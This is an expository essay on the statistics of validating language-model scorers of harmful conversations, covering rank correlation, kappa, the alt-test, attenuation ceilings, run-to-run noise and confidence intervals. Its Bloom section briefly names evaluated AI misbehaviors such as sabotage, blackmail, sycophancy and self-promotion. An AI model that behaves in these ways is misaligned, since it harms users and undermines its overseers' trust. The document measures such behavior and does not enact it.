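*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) takes the opposite view and prefers alpha to Pearson, Spearman and kappa, because alpha can handle different kinds of scale and missing ratings. These are good reasons to use alpha when many people have each rated part of a sample, but they matter little when a model has scored every item and each item has one reference rating. Alpha would also favor the swapping scorer over the shifted one, which is the wrong choice for a queue.

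### When rank correlation is the wrong test

A fixed threshold is the most obvious case where agreement matters, as the shifted scorer shows, and real scorers do have offsets. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) handles this with a two-step test of model judges. It first screens them by their correlation with the average human score, then measures agreement with kappa and compares the result with the kappa between humans, 0.801. This is reasonable, but the screen can reject a good scorer. In the earlier example with eight conversations, a scorer that marked the worst one and tied all the others had a tau-a of only 0.25, yet it would be perfect for a threshold that only the worst conversation should reach.

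Rank correlation is meaningless for harm categories that have no order. Suppose a model names the type of harm in six conversations, two each about harassment, self-harm and weapons. It gets self-harm right but swaps harassment and weapons. If the team numbers harassment 1, self-harm 2 and weapons 3, rho is -1. If it numbers weapons 2 and self-harm 3 instead, rho is 0.5 for the same answers, while kappa is 0 under both numberings.

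Estimates of how often harm occurs also need a different check. In the first example, 25% of the conversations score 7 or more by the people's ratings, but 50% do by the shifted scorer's. Estimates based on human judgments can shift too. In *DisaBench*, the share of harmful responses was 17.5% among those on which both annotators agreed, and 23.6% after a fifth rater had settled the disputed ones. The three tested models stayed in the same order, so their ranking was reliable but the estimates of their harm rates were not.

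A high kappa does not guarantee a good estimate of how common harm is either. *MHSafeEval* uses its scorer to measure the share of simulated counseling sessions that turn harmful. This share, its main result, was between 91% and nearly 100% for the eight chatbots it tested. Compared with one expert, the scorer flagged five dialogues as harmful that the expert did not, and missed seven that the expert did. These errors nearly cancel, so the scorer's harm rate was 88% and the expert's 90%. Compared with the other expert, the scorer had 14 false positives and four misses, so its harm rate was 86% and the expert's 74%. Yet kappa was higher for the second expert, at 0.39 against 0.33. A team that wants to know how common harm is should compare the scorer's harm rate directly with the expert's.

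### Replacing a human annotator

A company that wants the model to take over rating, so that fewer people have to label harm, needs to know whether the model does the job as well as another person would. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that neither correlations nor agreement coefficients can show this, because no one knows what value is good enough. On a hard task, even a careful person disagrees with the majority fairly often.

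The alt-test compares the model with each human annotator in turn. It needs at least three annotators, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

1. Leave one annotator out. For each item, measure how close that person's rating is to the ratings of the remaining annotators, and how close the model's rating is to them.
2. Count the share of items on which the model is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the model. Ties count for both.
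3. Test whether the model's share is significantly larger than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the money and time that the model saves.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The winning rate is the share of annotators whom the model beats. If it is at least 0.5, the model passes.

Suppose three people rate a conversation 2, 3 and 6, and the model rates it 3. When the third person is left out, the model's 3 is much closer than that person's 6 to the remaining ratings of 2 and 3, so the model wins the item. When the second person is left out, the item is a tie because that person and the model both gave a 3.

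A larger allowance, ε, makes the test easier to pass, and the choice has a large effect on the outcome. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε for four models on ten datasets, nearly all the models passed on every dataset with a value above 0.3, and nearly all failed with a value below 0.05. They recommend 0.2 when the model would replace experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, but they accept any value that researchers can justify, for example by the consequences of annotation mistakes. A missed case in safety work may do serious harm, which is a reason to choose a small ε. Calderon and colleagues also suggest requiring a winning rate above 0.5 in high-stakes fields.

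A model can pass the alt-test and still be a poor scorer for a queue. One of the datasets, SummEval, contains human ratings of machine-written summaries. A small model called Mistral-v3 had the best average result on it by the alt-test's own measure, although its correlation with the human ratings was only 0.12. This happened because of one aspect, factual consistency, on which people gave 89% of the summaries the top grade. Mistral also gave the top grade most of the time, while the other models gave it to only about 30% of summaries. Calderon and colleagues see this as a nuance that correlations miss, and offer a way to weight the rare grades more heavily. In triage, however, most traffic is harmless, so a model that calls nearly everything harmless will be close to the human ratings on most items and may be useless for finding the rest. Calderon and colleagues also describe a version of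 the test that uses ranks, for cases in which only the order matters.

Another weakness of the test for ratings of harm is that it rewards closeness to the other annotators. Its inventors point out that in hate speech, the one annotator who sees the problem often belongs to the group under attack, and they propose a variant that gives more weight to minority opinions.

The alt-test requires the same people to label all the items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement. Its test draws several human ratings for each item, replaces one with the model's, and recomputes Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if disagreement grows by no more than about a tenth. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) had similarly added the model to the pool of annotators and computed alpha for the mixed group. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. With the best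 prompt for each model, 95 of 201 combinations passed. With the default prompt, no model passed on a dataset of hate speech ratings.

### Matching the measure to the use

A validation report can include several statistics without being redundant. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) make this case in *BenGER*, a benchmark for German law. Their scorer grades exam solutions from 0 to 100, and three people graded each of 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written it. Although the subject is law, the set of tests transfers well to harm scores.

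One grading study used correlations to check the order of the scores and found a Pearson correlation of 0.76. Because a strict or lenient scorer could still have a high correlation, the study also reported the mean absolute error, which was 10.8 points. It used kappa, which was 0.60, to measure agreement on whether a solution passes, the decision that matters most to a student. It used the ICC to measure the reliability of the human graders, which was 0.84 for their average, and the alt-test to check whether the scorer could replace one of them.

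However, the mean absolute error does not show whether the scorer is consistently stricter than the human graders. The scorer's grades averaged 0.01 points below the human ones, so the 10.8-point error came from differences in both directions. A team that wants to detect an offset also needs to report the average signed difference.

On solutions written by language models, the correlation was still 0.64, but the winning rate in the alt-test fell from 0.60 to 0. A reader who saw only the correlation would not expect that drop. The samples were small, though. Each grader had marked between 7 and 21 solutions, and the confidence interval around the 0.60 ran from 0.15 to 0.95, so Nagl and colleagues treat the pass as only a promising sign.

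For harm scores, the choices look like this:

| Use | Main measure | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Order a review queue | Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau or Somers' D | An offset |
| Compare scorers that use different scales | The same rank correlation for each | Which scale is closer to the human one |
| Act at a fixed threshold | Precision and recall at the threshold, with kappa | The order on either side of the threshold |
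| Sort into ordered harm tiers | Weighted kappa or alpha, with recall for the top tier | The order within a tier |
| Name the type of harm | Kappa, with recall for each type | How severe the harm is |
| Estimate how common harm is | Difference between the scorer's rate and the human rate | Errors that cancel out |
| Read the score as an amount of harm | Absolute-agreement ICC, with the average signed difference | Errors at one particular threshold |
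| Replace a human annotator | Alt-test or AltRA-Test | Whether the human ratings are any good |
| Check the human ratings | Alpha or ICC among the humans | Mistakes that all the humans share |

### The most flattering number

A skeptic may suspect that researchers report rank correlation because it makes their scorer look good. The shifted scorer gives some support to this, with a rho of 1, a weighted kappa of 0.72 and a kappa of -0.10. Habit plays a part as well. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025), a study of model raters, takes Kendall's tau as its main measure on the ground that ranking correlation is the most common choice in the literature. That is a reason to report tau for comparison, but it has nothing to do with how anyone will use the ratings. (The study also reports the mean squared error, which does register an offset.)

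Rank correlation does not always give the most flattering figure, however. The swapping scorer has a rho of 0.90 and an ICC of 0.92. For the first expert in *MHSafeEval*, rho between the two sets of yes-or-no verdicts is 0.33, the same as kappa, while agreement is 87% and AC1 is 0.84. With this many coefficients available, anyone who picks one after seeing the results can probably find one that looks good, even if rank correlation is banned.

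The better safeguard is to write down the score's intended use first, because the use determines the measure. Before scoring any conversations, a team can commit to rho or Somers' D if it plans to order a queue, or to precision and recall at 80 if it plans to suspend accounts at that score. If the team later adds a threshold to a score that it validated for a queue, it needs a new test. Publishing the paired scores, or at least a table of counts, lets readers calculate other measures.

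### Agreement among the humans

Whichever measure is used for the scorer, it is still necessary to check how well the human raters agree with one another. A rank correlation is usually computed against the average human rating, which hides disagreement. A conversation can receive a reference rating of 4 on a seven-point scale from three people who all gave it a 4 or from three who gave it 1, 4 and 7. Both conversations count the same in the scorer's rho, although the second group plainly had no shared view of the harm. Such disagreement also limits how high any scorer's correlation can be.

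An agreement coefficient is the right tool for this check because the annotators are equals. Calderon and colleagues ask anyone who uses the alt-test to also report the reliability of the human ratings. Omar and colleagues show why with simulated data. Once alpha among the humans falls below 0.1, even a model that answers at random starts to pass their test, and they advise against using the test unless alpha is at least 0.2. On DICES-350, a dataset of safety ratings, alpha among the humans was 0.20, right at that limit, and in ten of the eleven cases they tried, it fell when a model replaced one of the people.

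## The human ratings that serve as the reference

When a scorer and the reference rating put two conversations in opposite orders, the correlation drops, even if the reference is wrong. If three tired people rate a dangerous conversation too low, a scorer that rates it correctly will have a lower correlation. Psychologists developed a correction for noise in ratings more than a century ago, but it only handles errors that vary from one rater to the next. It doesn't help when raters agree with one another but are rating the wrong thing.

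### Attenuation and the correlation ceiling

As a number, reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. The rest is noise. In 1904 Spearman showed how noise in two measurements attenuates, or weakens, the correlation between them. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, gives the formula as a way to recover the true correlation. Rearranged, it is

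observed correlation = true correlation × √(scorer's reliability × reference's reliability)

The true correlation is the one that noise-free scores and noise-free ratings would have.

Adding raters makes the reference more reliable. Suppose real differences in harm account for 40% of the variation in one person's ratings and noise for the other 60%, so that a single rater's reliability is 0.40. If three people rate each conversation independently, averaging keeps the real differences and cuts the noise to a third, from 60 to 20. Real differences now make up 40/(40 + 20), or 67%, of the variation. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result for any number of raters, k, when one rater has a reliability of r:

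reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k - 1) × r)

A perfect scorer has a reliability of 1 and a true correlation of 1, so its observed correlation is the square root of the reference's reliability. This is the correlation ceiling. With a single-rater reliability of 0.40, it rises as follows:

| Raters per conversation | Reliability of the average | Correlation ceiling | Observed correlation of one imperfect scorer |
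|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

The last column shows results for a single scorer. Its correlation with three raters is 0.70, and dividing by the ceiling of 0.82 gives about 0.86, its expected correlation with a noise-free reference. The same scorer would get 0.54 with one rater per conversation and 0.80 with ten. Two published correlations may therefore differ only because the studies used different numbers of raters.

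Human ratings are sometimes reliable enough that noise in them can't explain a scorer's low correlation. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 model responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.97. The reliability of their averaged ratings was 0.996, so the highest correlation a scorer could be expected to reach with that average is 0.998. A much lower correlation would be due almost entirely to the scorer.

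Dividing by the ceiling corrects for the raters' noise but not the scorer's. This is the right choice for triage, because reviewers work with the queue the scorer actually produces. The full formula also corrects for the scorer's noise, so its result describes a more consistent scorer than the one the company has.

Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, relays warnings that correcting a correlation for measurement error doesn't improve the measure or its predictive power, and that corrected and uncorrected correlations aren't directly comparable. A validation report should therefore give both, along with the reliability used in the correction.

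A corrected correlation can also exceed 1, as Moss points out. For example, an observed correlation of 0.85 divided by a ceiling of 0.82 gives 1.04. Both numbers are estimates from a limited sample, so a small excess can be due to sampling error. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, explain that a scorer can exceed the ceiling occasionally but not consistently, unless it is scoring its own training data, where it may have learned the raters' noise. A large excess is a reason to check for overlap between the training and test data, or for a reliability estimate that is too low.

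### What changes with ranks

These formulas describe the Pearson correlation. They only approximate rank correlations, and how closely depends on the data. Pieper and Voran derive the ceiling for Pearson and leave its extension to Spearman's rho for future work. *Measurement error and rank correlations* (Kitagawa, Nybom and Stuhler, 2018) sets out conditions under which noise pulls rho and tau toward zero, and develops a correction for ranks that assumes the noise is small. The correction worked well on simulated data and on Swedish records of parents' and children's incomes.

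If scores and ratings roughly follow a joint normal distribution, rho is so close to Pearson's correlation that the same ceiling applies. Tau is lower. The arcsine formula converts the ceiling of 0.82 to a tau of about 0.61, which is all that would be expected of a perfect scorer against those three raters. Dividing an observed tau by 0.82 would therefore make the scorer look much worse than it is.

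Harm ratings are usually far from normally distributed, because most traffic is harmless. Suppose 90 of 100 conversations are equally harmless and 10 are equally harmful. A perfect scorer gives each group one score. The human averages also separate the groups clearly, but tiny differences between raters leave no two averages exactly equal. The Pearson correlation is then almost 1, while rho is only about 0.52, because ranking the human averages puts the 90 harmless conversations in a meaningless order that the scorer doesn't reproduce. No correction based on Pearson reliability would reveal this problem. Rounding the human averages before ranking them removes most of the false order.

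Coarse rating scales also weaken correlations. In simulations for *smartcor* (2026), a software package that chooses between correlation measures, a true correlation of 0.8 came out about 0.11 too low on a three-category scale and 0.03 too low on a nine-category one. Asking people for a rating from 1 to 9 takes little more effort than asking for low, medium or high.

### Unequal noise and rho-Perfect

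The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that every conversation has the same number of raters and the same amount of noise. Neither is likely with harm ratings. A team may ask for extra ratings on difficult cases, and noise depends on where a conversation falls on the scale. Pieper and Voran note that the noise has to disappear at both ends, since a conversation can only average 7 out of 7 if everyone gives it a 7.

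Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, estimates the ceiling without these assumptions. The calculation needs only the individual ratings:

1. For each item, compute the variance of its ratings and divide by the number of ratings. This is the noise in that item's average.
2. Take the mean of these values over all items. Call it N.
3. Compute the variance of the item averages. Call it V.

rho-Perfect = √((V - N) / V)

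If three people rate a conversation 1, 4 and 7, their ratings have a variance of 9, and the conversation contributes 9/3 = 3 to the mean noise, N. A conversation that all three rate 4 contributes 0. If N is 0.5 over the whole sample and V is 2.5, the ceiling is √((2.5 − 0.5)/2.5), or 0.89. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

Cumlin tested the method on four datasets by splitting each one's raters into two halves. If the estimate is right, the square of rho-Perfect, computed from one half, should match the correlation between the halves. The two were close for one set of speech recordings (0.798 predicted, 0.801 observed), films (0.734 and 0.728) and music (0.499 and 0.502). For a second set of speech recordings, the prediction was somewhat low (0.258 and 0.297).

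Unequal numbers of ratings matter for the films, some of which had 5 ratings and others 583. The version of the ICC for averaged ratings put their reliability at 0.90, although the correlation between the two halves was only 0.73. The ICC would therefore set the ceiling at 0.95 when 0.85 is closer to the truth, making a good scorer appear to have more room for improvement than it does. Another common method, which compares overlapping groups of raters, was even less accurate, giving 0.72 on the second speech dataset, where the correlation between separate halves was 0.30.

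The ceiling is most useful for explaining why a scorer does worse on some material. Cumlin examined a model that predicts how good a speech recording sounds. Over all recordings, its correlation with listeners was 0.87 and the ceiling was 0.95. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation was 0.39 and the ceiling was 0.70. Noisy ratings account for part of that drop, but the model also fell from 92% of the ceiling to 56%, so it is worse at judging those recordings. A triage team could make the same comparison for each category of harm, to help tell whether a low correlation on self-harm, for example, comes from the scorer or from raters who can't agree on what counts as a warning sign.

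Rho-Perfect can underestimate the highest correlation a scorer could reach when the same people rate every item. Suppose the first of three raters always rates a conversation one point above the second, and the third always rates it one point below the second. Their average has no noise, so a perfect scorer could reach a correlation of 1. Yet each conversation's three ratings have a variance of 1, which the formula counts as noise. With a V of 2, it gives an estimate of 0.91. Subtracting each rater's own average from their ratings first solves the problem. When different people rate different conversations, differences in strictness do disturb the order, so the formula should count them as noise.

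### Tracking the consensus better than people do

A model can agree with the average of several people's ratings more than those people agree with one another. If single-rater reliability is 0.40, two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.40. A perfect scorer would have a correlation of 0.63 with either person's ratings and 0.82 with the average of three people's, because its scores have no noise and averaging reduces the noise in the ratings.

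An imperfect scorer with a true correlation of 0.70 would have a correlation of 0.57 with the average of three raters, higher than the 0.40 between two individual raters. This comparison is unfair to the raters, because an average is less noisy than one person's ratings. The fair figure for people is one person's correlation with the average of three others, which is √(0.40 × 0.67), or 0.52, by the attenuation formula. The scorer's correlation is still higher, but by much less.

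In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), sixteen managers and a model rated business advice written by AI. The model's rho with the managers' average was 0.715, while the mean rho between two managers was 0.158. By the formulas above, 0.158 implies that one manager would have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the other fifteen, which is the right figure to compare with 0.715. The model's correlation is well above both figures, but the comparison is based on only 40 observations (ten scenarios, each rated on four qualities).

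A team can avoid the problem by comparing the scorer with one annotator at a time. *Judge's Verdict* computes kappa between the model and each of three annotators separately, then averages the results. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behavior in AI models, takes a similar approach to its scorer's verdicts on rule violations, and reports a kappa of 0.71 between the scorer and single annotators and 0.76 between pairs of annotators. The scorer therefore agreed with a person nearly as well as another person did. A scorer with less noise than a person could exceed 0.76.

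### Clear cases and contested ones

A good overall figure can also depend on which items people disagreed about. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, split their results by how certain the human labels were. One of their datasets asks whether one sentence follows from another, with five human labels per item. Over all items, alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between a model and the human majority, which makes the model look as good as a person. The picture changed within the groups:

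| Items | Alpha among people | Alpha, model and human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All five people agree (58% of items) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree (25%) | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Less agreement (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Elangovan and colleagues conclude, with support from a simulation, that noisy labels create much of the illusion that models match people. When two people disagree on an item, a third label picked at random can't do worse than they did, because it matches one of them or neither. On a sample full of disputed items, even a random labeler can therefore seem to agree with people as well as they agree with each other.

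However, the gap in the first row needs care because the row includes only items on which all five people agreed, which makes their score 1.00 by construction. A sixth person would probably disagree on some of them. The model's 0.83 is more informative. It gave a different label on 11% of these items, and human noise is a poor explanation for that. For triage, these are the items to read first, to find out why the scorer put a conversation near the bottom when everyone rated it as severe.

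The rank correlations followed a similar pattern when models rated the relevance of summaries in SummEval. For the best model, rho with the median human rating was 0.71 where the three experts agreed and 0.42 where they agreed least. Attenuation would produce a drop like this. The spread of the ratings may also contribute, since people agree most at the extremes of a scale and items far apart are easier to order. The drop was much smaller when models rated coherence, from 0.62 to 0.57.

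On contested items, the scorer that looks best can change with the choice of human reference, so a team that chooses a scorer on such items is choosing partly by luck. On the least certain relevance ratings, Mistral Large had the highest rho with the median of the experts. When Elangovan and colleagues used a single expert as the reference, Claude 3 Sonnet came first, with a rho of 0.22.

### A scorer that disagrees with itself

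Automated scorers are noisy too. A language model normally picks its words with some randomness, so it can give the same conversation a 4 on one run and a 6 on the next. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three models three times each with identical prompts and measured agreement between runs. When the models judged whether a summary was faithful to its source, alpha between runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they chose the better of two chatbot conversations, the figures were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61% of cases. All three are open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, and the newest was the most consistent.

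As with human raters, one remedy is to combine several runs. Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy on the faithfulness task, averaged over faithful and unfaithful summaries, by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. The benefit could be larger in a queue with graded scores. Suppose one run has a reliability of 0.63 and a correlation of 0.60 with the reference. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three runs has a reliability of 0.84, and its correlation with the reference rises to about 0.69. Three runs triple the computing cost, which matters when a company scores millions of conversations. The company could limit the extra runs to conversations near the score cutoff set by its review capacity, where a small change in score determines whether anyone reads them.

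Turning off the randomness seems simpler, since the model then gives the same answer every time, but its main drawback is losing the benefit of averaging. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that it also reduced accuracy compared with an ordinary single run, though only by 0.2 to 0.7 points, about the size of the normal variation between runs. The scorer would appear perfectly reliable, but it would repeat any error it makes on a conversation every time.

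Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used a third method. Before a model writes its rating, it assigns a probability to each possible grade. Narayanan averaged the grades from 1 to 5, weighted by these probabilities. This takes a single pass, removes the randomness, and breaks most ties by producing fractional scores such as 3.7. It requires access to the probabilities.

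Whatever the method, a team should validate the scorer in the form it will use. A correlation based on the average of ten runs overstates the validity of a scorer that will score each conversation only once.

### Reliable raters who measure something else

Averaging works against errors that differ between raters or between runs. It does nothing about errors they share, and reliability can't detect those either.

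Narayanan demonstrates this with SummEval, in which 16 systems each summarized the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated all 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as coherence and relevance. Narayanan had one model score the summaries and compared those scores with each panel's ratings. Depending on the quality, the Pearson correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers.

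The crowdworkers' ratings were consistent, which counts against the obvious explanation that they were careless. One crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. For coherence, the reliability of the panel's average was 0.83, slightly higher than the experts' 0.79 because there were more crowdworkers. These reliabilities limit a scorer's correlation to 0.91 with the crowdworkers and 0.89 with the experts. Correcting for noise would raise the scorer's correlation with the crowdworkers only from 0.030 to 0.033. A team with only the crowdworkers' ratings would have trusted them as a reference and concluded that the scorer was useless.

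A weak scorer doesn't explain the low correlation with the crowdworkers either. Narayanan tried six sizes of the same model, the largest 64 times the smallest. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.05. The experts agreed with the crowdworkers no better than the scorer did, with a correlation of 0.01 to 0.07 between the two panels.

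Narayanan measured how much of the variation in ratings came from the system that wrote a summary and how much came from the article. The system explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowdworkers' ratings, no more than expected by chance. The article explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, well above chance. The crowdworkers apparently reacted to something that all sixteen summaries of an article had in common, which doesn't help identify the best one.

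The cause remains unknown, and the two panels worked under different conditions. The experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's first ratings before the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and alone. The experts' alpha was 0.41 after the first round and 0.71 after the second. Some of their later agreement may therefore come from persuasion, but the formulas above assume independent raters. Narayanan claims only that the panels can't replace each other, not that the experts are right.

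A harm rating could go wrong in a similar way. Raters might give every conversation about explosives a high rating, whether the model refused or gave full instructions. They would agree closely, so the ceiling on correlation would be high, but a scorer that recognized refusals would correlate less with their ratings than one that only detected dangerous topics. A team can check for this with little effort by having people rate several different responses to the same request. If the ratings barely change across responses, the raters are judging the request.

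Labels from other models are an even riskier reference, because models can agree with each other more than they agree with people. Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, gave 984 prompts to three small models, then had pairs of students and three large models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B) rank the three responses to each prompt by harm. A response could also get a 0 for harmless, which changed the meaning of the other ranks, so they used rank-biased overlap instead of rho. It runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much two rankings overlap at each depth. The large models' rankings scored 0.70 to 0.79 against one another and 0.53 to 0.60 against the students' rankings.

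That difference could come from noise in the students' rankings rather than a bias the models share, because noise would lower every model's match with the students (attenuation) without changing the matches between models. A subset of 85 prompts that two experts also ranked offers a better test. The students matched the experts more closely (0.66) than Claude (0.57), GPT-4o (0.50) or Llama (0.44) did, though the sample is small and the models date from 2024. People also called more responses harmful than the models did.

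### When people disagree about harm

All the formulas in this section treat disagreement among raters as noise. Sometimes it is noise, as when a rater misreads a sentence, gets bored or clicks the wrong button, and averaging is then the right response.

Differences in strictness also matter fairly little in a queue. In the DICES safety ratings, 123 people judged every conversation. In an earlier analysis, Narayanan found that demographic groups of these raters differed in how much they would tolerate before calling a conversation unsafe, but not in which conversations they flagged. This suggests that the split in SummEval may not carry over to harm ratings. But the annotators of *DisaBench* gave the highest ratings to harms close to their own experience, so they differed in how they ranked the harms.

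Averaging is most misleading when a few raters see something that the others miss. Suppose ten people rate a message that contains a slang term for recruiting minors. Eight don't know the term and rate the message 1 out of 7, while the two who know it rate it 7. The average is 2.2, so the message ranks below a rude joke that everyone rates 3. If a scorer detects the slang and correctly ranks the message at the top, its correlation with the average ratings falls. The ceiling doesn't reveal the problem either, because rho-Perfect treats the two 7s as noise.

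More raters would make the average more reliable, but not a better reference. If the alpha of 0.20 in DICES is the reliability of one rater, the average of all 123 has a reliability of 0.97 and a ceiling of 0.98. Another large group of similar people would then produce nearly the same average, even if the people within each group disagreed with each other.

Asking the same people again would help separate mistakes from real disagreement. If the two raters who gave the message a 7 give it a 7 again a month later, they know or believe something that the others don't. If the 7s come from different people the second time, they were probably mistakes. Haldar and Hockenmaier recommend collecting repeat ratings and report that existing benchmarks for generated text lack them.

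Teams can also keep the individual ratings and compute the scorer's correlation with each group of raters as well as with the overall average. For triage, it may make sense to use a second reference that gives more weight to high ratings, such as the average of each conversation's two highest. The slang message would then get a 7. This reference is noisier, though, because two careless high ratings are enough to send a harmless conversation to the top. Which error is worse depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with wasting a reviewer's time, and the ratings don't measure either.

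## How to read the size of a coefficient

A rho of 0.86 can come from an excellent scorer or from an easy set of conversations. To tell which, a reader needs to know how many items the team compared, how it chose them, and whether it ranked single items or averages. Bloom, an open-source testing tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, is a useful example because its developers published many of these details.

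### Bloom's 40 transcripts

Bloom measures how often a model shows a particular bad behavior, such as sabotage or going along with a user's delusions. An AI agent makes up scenarios and plays them out with the model under test. A scorer then grades each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears. Bloom is meant for comparing models, not for triage, but its scorer does the same job as a triage scorer, which is grading transcripts.

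While developing the scorer described in *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) read transcripts by hand and revised the scorer's setup whenever they noticed a type of failure. Once the setup was final, they hand-labeled 40 transcripts chosen from across the range of scores. These covered 12 behaviors, including blackmail, sycophancy and self-promotion. Eleven models then graded the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human ranking, with a rho of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75.

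The team also sorted the grades into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10), and compared Opus 4.1's bands with the human ones. The two agreed most consistently in the low and high bands. Bloom counts a behavior as present from 7 upward, so its users care more about the extremes than about the exact order in the middle. The team read the few transcripts that either Opus 4.1 or the human graded low and the other graded high, and found no systematic error. Some were full of technical jargon, and others could reasonably be read either way. The result is encouraging, but some of the better agreement at the extremes would appear with any scorer, because a grade near the end of a scale can be wrong in only one direction.

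In another test, several models graded each of 50 transcripts five times. The Claude models, Sonnet 4 in particular, almost never changed their grades. GPT-5's grades varied much more, especially on transcripts with high average grades. Noise there would do the most harm in triage, because reviewers should see those conversations first. Noise may also explain part of why GPT-5's rho with the human labels was only 0.47. If so, averaging several runs would raise the rho.

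Gupta and colleagues add that Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 probably did best partly because the team had refined the prompts around those two models' failures. The eleven coefficients are therefore not a fair ranking of the models. GPT-5 was a poor scorer with these prompts, but it might do much better with prompts written for it. The 0.86 for Opus 4.1 is less affected, provided that the team had not used any of the 40 transcripts to refine the prompts.

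### Confidence intervals

Forty transcripts is a small sample, and a different forty would have given a different rho. To estimate how different, one first converts rho to a scale on which its random error is roughly normal (the Fisher transformation):

z = ½ × ln((1 + rho) / (1 - rho))

standard error of z = √((1 + rho²/2) / (n - 3))

This standard error comes from Bonett and Wright's *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations* (2000). For Opus 4.1, rho is 0.856 before rounding, so z is 1.278 and its standard error is 0.192. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction puts z between 0.902 and 1.655. Converting both ends back to correlations with the hyperbolic tangent gives a 95% interval for rho of about 0.72 to 0.93.

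The table applies the same calculation to six of the eleven models, all from 2025, using the coefficients in a chart that Anthropic published with its announcement of Bloom. The third column gives the approximate share of transcript pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the human ratings, assuming that scores and ratings follow a joint normal distribution. Random guessing would give 50%.

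| Scorer | Rho | Pairs in the human order | 95% interval for rho | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 | 83% | 0.72 to 0.93 | below 0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 | 78% | 0.54 to 0.87 | below 0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.70 | 75% | 0.47 to 0.84 | below 0.001 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 66% | 0.17 to 0.69 | 0.002 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 | 59% | -0.05 to 0.54 | 0.09 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 | 58% | -0.09 to 0.51 | 0.15 |

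Larger samples narrow the confidence interval slowly. For a rho of 0.80, it runs from 0.62 to 0.90 with 40 items, from 0.70 to 0.87 with 100, and from 0.75 to 0.84 with 300.

The formula is an approximation. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* cites findings that it is fairly accurate, but Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, cite a 2002 study that found such approximations inaccurate. They derive intervals that allow for ties, which matter on a ten-point scale, and provide code to compute these intervals.

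The bootstrap is a simpler alternative. A computer draws 40 transcripts at random from the original 40, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes rho. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The two methods can agree closely. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of language skills, compared the average score of three models with the average rating of three linguists on 300 translations. Rho was 0.79, with a bootstrap interval of 0.73 to 0.83. The formula gives 0.74 to 0.83.

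Both methods assume that the items are independent, and it is easy to overcount independent items. Ozturk Birim and colleagues, for example, compared a model with sixteen domain experts on 40 observations, which came from rating ten items on four qualities each. If all 40 observations were independent, their rho of 0.715 would have an interval of about 0.49 to 0.85. If the four ratings of an item mostly rise and fall together, the effective sample size is closer to ten, and the interval widens to about 0.07 to 0.94. The correct interval lies between these two, and a bootstrap that resamples whole items, with all four ratings attached, would estimate it. Triage samples have the same problem when they contain several conversations from one user.

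### Comparing two scorers

The intervals for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 overlap between 0.72 and 0.87, but this doesn't settle whether the two could be equally good. Both models graded the same transcripts, and the team compared them with the same labels. A human labeling error therefore lowers both coefficients, and an unusually easy transcript raises both, so much of the luck cancels out in the difference between them.

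A paired test accounts for both models having graded the same 40 transcripts by using the correlation between their scores, which was 0.85. An unpaired test, which treats the transcripts as two separate sets, gives a p-value of about 0.24 for the difference. A standard test for two correlations that share a variable gives about 0.03, or about 0.05 with Bonett and Wright's larger standard error. The paired results are moderate evidence that Opus 4.1 is better with these prompts, while the unpaired result is almost no evidence.

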